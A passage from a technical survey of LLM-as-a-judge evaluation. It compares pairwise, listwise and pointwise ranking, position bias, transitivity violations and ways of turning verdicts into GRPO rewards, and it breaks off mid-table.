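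Some judges tend to favour the first answer they see, and others the second. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages and found that they tended to favour the first answer, to a degree that varied with the language and the criterion. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second when comparing summaries. Of the 908 comparisons in which the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794, and whichever came first in both orders in one.

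The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Among the pairs where swapping the order changed its choice, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases in the reading task and 3% in the essay task. A developer therefore can't use the position bias measured on one task to correct a judge's results on another.

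### When the two orders disagree

Zheng and colleagues describe two ways to deal with position bias. A developer can run each comparison in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and call any disagreement a tie. Or the developer can run each comparison once, with the answers in random order. Randomising needs half as many comparisons, and across thousands of prompts it keeps position bias from favouring either chatbot. On a single prompt, the better answer can still lose because of its position.

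Calling a pair a tie whenever the two presentation orders give different results can discard a lot of data. In *WARP* (2026), which used this rule, 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes a more lenient version, which keeps the winner if one order produces a winner and the other a tie. Pairs with opposite winners in the two orders remain unresolved.

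TrustJudge uses the probabilities of the verdicts to resolve such pairs. It adds up each outcome's probability in the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total:

total for an outcome = its probability with A first + its probability with B first

Suppose a judge compares blue-sky answers A and B and gives these probabilities:

| Order | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
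| B first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

In its written verdicts, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so the result under the stricter rule is a tie. A wins on the totals, because the judge preferred A more strongly when A was first than it preferred B when B was first. For judges whose probabilities at the verdict are hard to locate, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model.

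*The Format is the Filter* (2026) includes a calculation that separates the judge's preference from its position bias. It converts verdicts into numbers from +2, when the first answer is much better, to −2, when the second is much better. A preference for an answer changes sign when that answer moves to the other position, but a preference for a position does not. This gives two formulas:

preference = (verdict in the original order − verdict after the swap) / 2

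position bias = (verdict in the original order + verdict after the swap) / 2

If a judge says "first much better" and then, after the answers are swapped, "first slightly better", the verdicts are +2 and +1. The preference is 0.5 in favour of the answer originally shown first, and the position bias is 1.5. The calculation assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal. It is also less accurate near the ends of the scale, since a judge that would give +2 on quality alone can't give a higher score because of position.

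If a judge has no preference between two answers, no method can recover one. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. Many of GPT-3.5's averages were close to 0.5, while GPT-4-Turbo's usually still favoured one answer clearly.

Running both orders doubles the number of calls, but some of the second runs may be unnecessary. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded while four judges compared answers in one order. The probes were better than a baseline without access to the activations at predicting which verdicts would change after a swap. A developer could therefore repeat only the comparisons whose verdicts are likely to change. This requires access to the judge's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

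### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest way to turn verdicts into rewards is to compare every pair and calculate each answer's win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins. If a judge gets all six blue-sky comparisons right, A wins three, B two, C one and D none. GRPO then computes the same advantages as it would from points assigned by rank.

If the judge makes one mistake and prefers C to A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D.

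| Answer | Win rate, no mistake | Advantage, no mistake | Win rate, one mistake | Advantage, one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.34 | 2/3 | +0.58 |
| B | 2/3 | +0.45 | 2/3 | +0.58 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 2/3 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.73 |

The cycle becomes a three-way tie, so training encourages the correct answer A no more strongly than answer C, which says that the sky reflects the oceans. If best-of-N broke the tie at random, the user would get C a third of the time.

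A more elaborate ranking method would not help here. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compares five methods, one of which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The orders ABCD, BCAD and CABD each contradict one verdict, so all three are equally good, and there is no way to tell from the verdicts alone which one the judge got wrong.

Win rates can mislead when answers have faced different opponents, because beating three weak answers counts as much as beating three strong ones. A Bradley–Terry fit takes the opponents into account. It searches for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, by maximising this sum over all ordered pairs of answers:

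sum of (number of times i beat j) × ln P(i beats j)

In the example with the cycle, the fit gives A, B and C equal scores. D never won, so lowering its score always makes the verdicts more probable, and its best score is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues usually avoid this by counting the judge's probabilities as fractions of a win. If the judge gives A, B and C each a 0.9 probability of beating D, then D's score is 2.2 below theirs. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of this gap, so the advantages are still +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D.

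Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same kind of score in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)]

A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning, and a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Chess organisations update ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. This dependence is unnecessary when the set of answers is fixed, and Xu and colleagues instead fit all the verdicts at once and then convert the scores to Elo points.

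### Cycles and contradictory ties

Verdicts are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A cycle breaks this rule, as in the example above. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* measures how common cycles are by dividing their number by the number of groups of three answers. The example has four answers, which form four such groups, and one of these is a cycle, so the rate is 25%. A judge that picked winners by flipping a coin would have the same rate on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three answers are cycles.

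Judges allowed to declare ties can also produce contradictory ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern is not always a mistake. Suppose the true quality of three answers is 2, 1.3 and 0.6, and the judge can detect only differences of at least 1. It will call the two neighbouring pairs ties and correctly prefer the first answer to the third. Wang and colleagues' definition of a cycle includes mixed cases, in which A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.

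TrustJudge measured how many sets of answers contained at least one violation of either kind. The baseline ran each comparison in both orders and counted disagreements as ties. The alternative added the probabilities from the two orders.

| Judge | Sets of four, baseline | Sets of four, probabilities added | Sets of five, baseline | Sets of five, probabilities added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
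| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Larger sets have higher violation rates partly because they contain more groups of three in which a violation can occur. A set of four contains four such groups, and a set of five contains ten. If the groups are treated as independent, the 70B Llama's 7.2% violation rate for sets of four corresponds to a rate of about 2% for groups of three.

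Brocai and Becker report that 85% to 90% of the baseline violations involved ties. The baseline creates many of these ties because it records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. Position bias in comparing two answers can therefore look like a contradiction among three. Adding the probabilities produces fewer ties, so there are fewer chances for them to conflict.

The change also raised the judges' agreement with known labels, from 72.1% to 78.9% for the 3B Llama, from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B one and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. A tie counted as an error whenever the label marked one answer as better, so some of this gain comes from declaring fewer ties. Transitivity alone would not have shown an improvement in accuracy, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle but could still be wrong.

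Xu and colleagues studied non-transitive preferences that position bias did not fully explain, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 compare three models' answers to the same instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability and for 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5's rate was between 21% and 23% in every case. For over 96% of the instructions, the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5's preferences.

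GPT-4-Turbo still produced some transitivity violations on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Compared with choosing one order at random, averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but made preferences less transitive. Allowing ties increased position bias and also made preferences less transitive.

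Preferences can also be inconsistent in strength without forming a cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores add up, so if A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, A should beat C with probability of about 0.84. A judge that gives 0.55 instead still ranks A above C, but by too small a gap. Xu and colleagues found an example of inconsistent strength in models' average win rates. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

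Newer judges can also have high violation rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences about long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

One explanation is that a judge switches between criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that combining several consistent orders can produce a cycle, a familiar result in voting theory. Suppose a judge uses accuracy, brevity and vividness a third of the time each. It ranks the blue-sky answers A > B > C for accuracy, C > A > B for brevity, and B > C > A for vividness. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, so running the judge more often would only confirm the cycle.

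If shifting criteria cause inconsistency, setting the criteria in advance should reduce it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this by having a judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers. Two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) had a judge assess each checklist item separately instead of giving one overall verdict, which made cycles less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

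*Back to Blackwell* also counted how often a set of answers had no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats all the others. The answers all came from one small Qwen model, and both cycles and sets without a winner were frequent once the sets were large enough. Best-of-N has no clear best answer to return when a set lacks a Condorcet winner, but it is not affected by a cycle among the worst answers.

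### Two measures of consistency

Feng and colleagues used two measures that work on any set of answers because they need no human labels. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If the judge gives the same verdicts in both orders, the blue-sky cycle scores 0 for instability. It scores 2 for order violation, because reversing C's win over A means changing the verdict in each order.

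The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions, giving 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, similar to how the answers in best-of-N or GRPO all come from one policy. The table gives results for three of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violations, easy | Order violations, hard |
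|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |

The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but this is true only of Gemini. The judges ran with their default sampling settings, so the figures also include some random variation.

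Nearly all the order violations counted by the second measure come from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers or between runs, rather than from cycles among stable preferences. Each unstable pair, meaning one with conflicting verdicts, needs at least one change, so there are always at least as many order violations as unstable pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.75 unstable pairs and 4.08 order violations per hard question, and GPT-5-Chat averaged 6.54 and 6.70.

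Twenty graduate students did the same task on a sample of 50 questions. Their instability was 14.5% on easy sets and 33.2% on hard ones. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreements between people and don't measure how often one person would change their own verdict when the order is reversed.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that such figures make judges look worse than they are, because judges are inconsistent mostly on pairs of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another wins 52% of the time, so reversing that verdict hardly changes how well the scores fit the data. An answer that scores 3 higher should win 95% of the time, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error. Reversing any verdict changes its log-probability by the gap between the two scores.

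They tested this on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Overall, it chose the same text in both orders for 80% of pairs, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. However, GPT-5.4-mini's final ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of pairs, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68.

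Across six judges and both collections, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. Consistency on all pairs correlated with it at 0.56, which could be due to chance because there were only 12 data points. No judge produced a pure cycle, although up to 29% of groups of three contained contradictory ties.

Feng and colleagues found a much stronger relationship. Among their 13 judges, instability had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known answers. However, Feng's team measured accuracy by counting individual wrong verdicts, while Brocai and Becker looked at the final ranking of 200 texts. Each text took part in 199 comparisons, so mistakes on close pairs could largely cancel out.

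Best-of-N and GRPO are more like the hard sets of Feng and colleagues than like a collection of school texts, because the answers come from one policy, many pairs are close in quality, and each answer in a group of eight has only seven opponents. GRPO can also magnify small differences in win rate. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when the candidates have similar quality.

### The cost of comparing every pair

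Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 4,950 for 100, or 9,900 for 100 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *IRPM*, a method for training pointwise judges, uses the same example to explain why pairwise judges need so much computation, though it describes them as usually the most accurate. For a GRPO group of 64 answers, comparing all pairs in both orders would take 4,032 judge calls per prompt, while pointwise rating would take 64.

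Each call is also longer because it includes two answers. If 100 answers have 500 tokens each, a pointwise judge reads 50,000 tokens of answers, while a pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders reads 9.9 million. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that reasoning before each verdict adds further computation.

If the judge compares every answer with a single reference answer, the number of calls drops to n, or 2n if it judges each pair in both orders, but the ranking then depends on the choice of reference. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models this way 20 times, using a different model as the reference each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all the lists, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two lists.

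Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking that agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so four more pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking.

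Xu and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer comparisons, based on Swiss tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. A new model first faces one near the middle of the existing ranking, then one ranked higher or lower depending on the outcome. Adding a model to a list of 20 this way takes five match-ups instead of 19, and the resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full tournament.

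The method is riskier for ranking answers to a single prompt than for ranking models. A comparison between two models covers a whole set of instructions, so individual mistakes largely average out. The judge compares two answers to one prompt only once, or twice if their order is swapped, and one wrong verdict can put an answer in the wrong half of the ranking. Sorting algorithms have the same weakness. Merge sort can rank 100 answers with at most 573 comparisons, but it skips the remaining pairs by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive, so it returns a ranking even when those preferences form a cycle.

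A knockout tournament needs even fewer comparisons. Each one eliminates an answer, so finding a winner among 100 takes 99 comparisons, or 198 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle, the first-round pairings can decide the winner. In the blue-sky example, A wins if the first round pairs A with D and B with C. B wins if it pairs A with C and B with D, and C wins if it pairs A with B and C with D.

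A knockout can also eliminate the best answer after a single wrong judgment. If the judge decides each comparison correctly with a probability of 0.9, the best of 64 answers will win all six of its rounds only 53% of the time. If every pair is compared instead, the best answer could lose several of its 63 comparisons and still finish first.

A knockout tournament is enough for best-of-N, which only needs the best answer, but GRPO needs a reward for every answer, and a knockout only shows the round in which each one lost. Half of the 64 answers would lose in the first round and share the lowest reward, and the second-best answer would be among them if it was paired with the best one.

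## Listwise ranking

A listwise judge ranks all the candidates in a single call, so its ranking can't contain a cycle. But the prompt is longer, and the candidates can appear in many different orders.

### One prompt, one order

In their listwise prompt, Wang, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o a conversation and seven answers labeled A to G, and asked it to list the letters from best to worst, breaking ties at random. Best-of-N requires only the winner, so the judge can write a single letter. A developer could also use only the winner in GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. With four answers, the advantages would be +1.73 for the winner and −0.58 for each of the others, so training would discourage the second-best answer as strongly as the worst.

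Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 comparisons. *RankBuffer* (2026) tests a method that reduces this to 21 by running three shuffled knockout tournaments. A listwise judge ranks all eight in one call. If each answer has 500 tokens, its prompt contains 4,000 tokens of answers, as many as eight pointwise prompts combined.

However, those 4,000 tokens must fit in one prompt, and each additional answer adds 500. Yu and colleagues trained their listwise judge, RewardAnything, with prompts limited to 2,048 tokens, so the answers in a list of ten could average at most about 200 tokens each.

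Listwise ranking comes from document search, where a fast program finds candidate passages and a slower model reorders them. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, which numbers the passages and prompts the model to reply with an order such as "[2] > [3] > [1]". ChatGPT couldn't handle 100 passages at once, so the researchers had it rank overlapping windows of 20, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up ten places at a time, which takes nine calls. The best ten passages in each window are ranked again in the next, so a good passage can move from the bottom to the top, but the lower part of the list remains only partly sorted. This matters little for search or best-of-N, which need only the top of the list, but it matters more for GRPO, which uses every rank.

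### From ranks to rewards

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) converts a judge's ranking of n answers into evenly spaced rewards:

reward = 1 − 2 × (rank − 1) / (n − 1)

Four answers get rewards of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 would work equally well, since GRPO turns both sets into the same advantages as the earlier points by rank: +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

*GOPO* (2026) sets the advantages directly instead of calculating them as GRPO does. The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. For four answers, these are 1.49 times the values above, so they push the policy harder in the same direction. The method starts with numerical rewards but uses only their order. *GOPO* argues that this improves training on tasks that a program can't check. Discarding the gaps between the rewards could help if they are mostly noise, but otherwise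 it loses useful information.

Both methods treat neighbouring answers as equally far apart in quality. Suppose one group of four answers has true qualities of 8, 6, 4 and 2, while another has three excellent explanations of why the sky is blue, which differ only in wording, and one useless paragraph. Even if a judge ranks both groups correctly, the two groups receive the same four rewards.

| Rank | Quality, evenly spaced group | Quality, three excellent answers | Advantage from rank, both groups | Advantage from quality, three excellent answers |
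|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.0 | +1.34 | +0.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.9 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.8 | −0.45 | +0.55 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

The rank-based advantages are right for the evenly spaced group, but in the other group they discourage an excellent answer. In a group with one excellent answer and three useless ones, they would encourage the best of the useless answers.

The harm depends on how the judge orders answers that are almost equally good. If it orders the three excellent ones at random, each gets an advantage of +0.45 on average, so the errors mostly cancel over many prompts. If it always puts the longest first, the policy learns to write longer answers. The gap in advantage between first and third place is 1.79 when advantages come from ranks and 0.06 when they come from quality.

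*GRRM* (2026), which trains policies for machine translation, warns that any reversed pair in a ranking gives GRPO a misleading training signal. With evenly spaced rewards, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes their rewards by the same amount whether they are almost identical or far apart in quality.

Allowing ties would help. If the three excellent answers tied and shared the average of the first three ranks, their advantages would be +0.58 each, and the useless answer would get −1.73. But listwise prompts often don't allow ties. Yu and colleagues tell their judge to rank one answer above another even when it has given both the same score.

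### Direct lists and lists built from pairs

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested two listwise prompts. One asks for the ranking directly, while the other first asks for a verdict on every pair (21 pairs for seven answers). They used only GPT-4o, because the task is difficult and needs long prompts. The table shows how often the judge's most likely output put a pair of answers in the right order.

| Output | Nectar, 7 answers | RM-Bench, 6 answers | MT-Bench, 6 answers |
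|---|---|---|---|
| Direct list | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% |
| List after pairwise verdicts | 82.2% | 62.4% | 83.7% |
| The pairwise verdicts themselves | 80.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% |

GPT-4o itself produced the Nectar labels by comparing separate pairs, so that column shows how well the judge agrees with itself. The direct list was also the most accurate on the other two datasets, and on MT-Bench it beat the same judge's pointwise ratings.

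The researchers suggest that writing the pairwise verdicts first narrows the judge's probabilities, as written explanations do in pointwise rating. This can't fully explain the difference, because the direct list also performs better when only the most likely output counts. Another possible cause is that the judge makes mistakes in the 21 verdicts, which it writes without reasoning, and then carries them into the list.

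The direct list also had the strongest position bias. The researchers correlated the judge's preference between two answers with the distance between their positions in the prompt. On Nectar, the correlation was 0.118 for the direct list and 0.086 for the pairwise verdicts, and the pattern was the same on the other datasets. GPT-4o favoured answers that came earlier. The correlations are small, so position probably matters mostly when answers are close in quality.

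We can measure how strongly a judge prefers one answer to another from the probabilities it assigns as it writes the ranking. Suppose it ranks C first and A second. For first place, it gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.1. For second place, it gives A 0.5 and B 0.4. A's share of the probability given to A and B is 0.67 for first place and 0.56 for second. The average, 0.61, is the strength of the judge's preference for A over B.

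Using these strengths changed the direct list's accuracy by less than a point, but brought its predictions closer to the labels. On MT-Bench, the mean squared error fell from 0.168 to 0.133. A developer could average an answer's strengths against all the others to get unevenly spaced rewards. The three excellent answers in the example would then get similar rewards, far above the useless one's. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test these rewards in training.

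### Shuffling the list

A pair of answers has only two possible orders, but four answers have 24 and eight have 40,320, too many for a developer to try. Position bias can also be more complicated than a preference for the first answer. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave two models shuffled lists of 20 passages and counted how often the models' rankings reversed the input order of each pair. Without position bias, this rate would be the same throughout the list. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle more often than pairs at either end, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start.

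Their remedy, permutation self-consistency, shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and finds the order that differs from those rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose three shuffles of the blue-sky answers produce the rankings ABCD, BACD and ACBD. The order ABCD differs from the second ranking on A and B, and from the third on B and C. Every other order has more than two differences, so ABCD is the combined ranking.

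When GPT-4 sorted arithmetic expressions by value, using 20 shuffles raised the correlation between its ranking and the correct order from 83.5% to 89.6%. Across the tasks, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 gave. The method barely helped RankVicuna, a ranking model whose training had already included shuffled lists.

Newer judges can benefit too. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 300 prompts from the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2. It also ran the same order seven times to check whether extra calls alone would help. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

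| Judge | One order, once | Same order, seven times | Seven different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Repeating the same order made almost no difference, so the gains came from changing the order. The paper's main results are higher, at 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and 89.7% for Claude, but they average three runs of the method and take 21 calls per prompt. In those results, GPT-5.4 corrected 21 wrong choices and replaced five right ones with wrong ones. Claude corrected 17 and got seven newly wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In a single run, three orders worked as well as seven for GPT-5.4.

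Huang and colleagues combine the judge's scores, its rankings and two smaller signals, but using the rankings alone worked about as well. They average the rankings with a Borda count, which gives four answers 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from best to worst. For the rankings ABCD, BACD and ACBD, A gets 8 points, B 6, C 4 and D 0.

These totals are no longer evenly spaced. GRPO would turn them into advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, so C would be discouraged much less at −0.17 than at the −0.45 it would get from a single ranking. Shuffling can also reduce the equal-spacing problem, because answers whose ranks vary between orders end up with similar totals. It doesn't help if the judge ranks the longest of several equally good answers first in every order.

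Ranking all the answers at once reduces how much the judge has to read, but repeating the ranking in shuffled orders offsets some of that reduction. With seven orders, the judge reads each answer seven times. If it instead compares every pair in both orders, it reads each answer six times when there are four answers and 14 times when there are eight, so shuffling requires less reading only for longer lists.

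Shuffling may also be unnecessary for a judge with little position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the score options in a rubric instead of the order of the answers. Balancing the orders improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. A developer can measure position bias on a sample before deciding whether to shuffle.

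A ranking may also vary less between runs than pointwise scores do. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge assess eight answers to each of 500 prompts four times. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 when the judge ranked the answers together. Part of this difference could come from how each method spreads out its rewards. As with pairwise verdicts, stable results can still contain position bias.

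### Malformed rankings

A pointwise judge only has to return one valid score, but a listwise judge ranking eight answers must return each of the eight labels exactly once. It may leave out an answer, repeat one or invent a label. If it ranks four answers, A to D, as "C > A > D", a program could put the missing answer B last, but training would then discourage B because of the judge's mistake.

*RankBuffer* instead retries malformed replies, which for a listwise judge means processing the whole long prompt again. Wang, Zhang and Choi count a reply without a valid verdict as a tie. If GRPO treated all the answers as tied, that prompt would provide no training signal, and so no misleading one. A developer who controls how the judge generates text can prevent missing and repeated labels by allowing only unused labels, though this doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

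Malformed replies can also make a judge look worse than it is. In a test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better answer in 36.6% of the mathematics pairs in RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%. A strong model is unlikely to prefer wrong answers that often, so many of its replies were probably unusable.

### RewardAnything

RewardAnything is a listwise judge that ranks answers according to a principle, a written description of what makes an answer good. The principle may be that answers should be encouraging, for example, or that they should use clear language without jargon. In a single call, the judge writes its reasoning, scores each answer from 1 to 5 and ranks them all. Yu and colleagues trained it from Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 lists of answers. To get the correct rankings, they combined the verdicts of four larger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

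The judge itself was trained with GRPO. It wrote 20 evaluations of each list, and a program computed their rewards, weighting accuracy at 85% and format at 15%. The format reward checks, among other things, that the output is valid, covers the answers and ranks them consistently with their scores. The accuracy reward depends on the gaps between the answers' scores. If three answers should score 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

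RM-Bench tests whether a judge prefers correct answers to wrong but more detailed or better formatted ones. On this benchmark, RewardAnything roughly matches RM-R1, a pairwise judge four times its size, overall and has a clear lead on the hardest pairs, with 84.4% against 76.7%. RewardAnything scored 86.4% averaged over the three difficulty levels and 83.1% averaged over the four subject areas, while RM-R1 scored 83.9% on both. RewardAnything's starting model scored 75.0%.

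The wording of the principle affected these results. On the hardest pairs, the judge did worse when the principle gave length and accuracy equal weight than when it put accuracy first. The judge could do worse with a principle that only named several goals than with the vague "Good responses are preferred". It did best with principles that included rules for resolving conflicts between goals.

The researchers also built a test, RABench, with 50 principles that were not used to train the judge. RewardAnything put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for its starting model, 80.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. The reference rankings came from the same four models that had supplied the training labels, though human annotators checked them. This could favour RewardAnything as well as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

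Yu and colleagues also trained a policy with GRPO, using RewardAnything as the only source of rewards. The principle was that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, without refusing safe ones. After training, the policy refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its refusals of harmful ones were constructive. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers to those of a policy trained with a scalar reward model, but GPT-4.1 had helped label RewardAnything's training data.

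Yu and colleagues argue that pointwise rating ignores the differences between answers and generalises less well, although they accept that it takes little compute and that its widely spread rewards can help training. Their main objection to pairwise ranking is that comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. They add that pairwise training data usually don't state why one answer is better, and that Elo scores become unstable when preferences are not transitive.

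Efficiency is a strong argument for listwise ranking, though shuffling weakens it. The argument about unstated criteria doesn't favor listwise ranking, because a pointwise or pairwise prompt can also include a principle. In the RABench tests, the pointwise models were all scalar reward models trained on fixed preferences, so their lower scores could reflect that training rather than the format.

The most direct evidence for listwise training comes from an experiment that compared a judge trained on whole lists with one trained on the same lists split into pairs. The listwise judge scored 81.9% on RABench, and the pairwise judge scored 73.2%. But RABench tests judges on ranking whole lists, which only the listwise judge was trained to do.

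## Whether the formats agree and which is more accurate

People who prefer comparisons to ratings usually argue that comparing two answers is easier than rating one, so the verdicts are more accurate and make better rewards. For example, a reader of answers A and B about the blue sky can tell that A is better, but may struggle to say whether A deserves an 8 or a 9.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the idea that comparing items is easier than rating them to Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. The paper also cites evidence from document search, where asking a language model which of two documents was more relevant improved rankings by more than 10% on average over rating each document separately.

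### Agreement with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts in both formats with human verdicts. Six chatbots answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. In a separate test, it scored each answer alone, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the winner. The table shows how often verdicts on the chatbots' first replies agreed, with the number of votes in brackets.

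| Verdicts compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing, and people | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4 scoring, and people | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

With ties excluded, the two formats look equally good. With ties included, comparing is six points ahead.

Excluding ties hides the difference because it removes many of the pairs on which the formats differ. The right-hand column includes only votes where both the person and GPT-4 picked a winner. This excluded 36% of the votes when GPT-4 compared answers and 42% when it scored them, because scoring produced more ties. GPT-4 picked the same winner as the person in 54% of all votes when comparing and 49% when scoring.

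Excluding ties can make the less accurate format look better. Suppose a test has 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and a judge gets 90% of the easy pairs right in either format. On the hard pairs, scoring always produces a tie, while comparing is right 70% of the time. With ties excluded, scoring is 90% accurate and comparing is 82% accurate. If each tie counts as half right, scoring drops to 74% and comparing stays at 82%.

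Hard pairs are common when all the answers come from one policy, so a test that leaves them out is weak evidence of how well a judge would supply rewards. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones, even with ties excluded.

GPT-4's scores and comparisons agreed 97% of the time when both picked a winner, but only 70% of the time when ties were included. In most disagreements, one format picked a winner and the other gave a tie.

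### Conflicts within one judge

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own comparisons. They counted a conflict if the higher-scoring answer lost or tied the comparison, or if one of two equally scored answers won. The table shows the share of pairs in conflict, first with written scores from 1 to 5 and then with expected scores on a 100-point scale.

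| Judge | Written 5-point scores | Expected 100-point scores |
|---|---|---|
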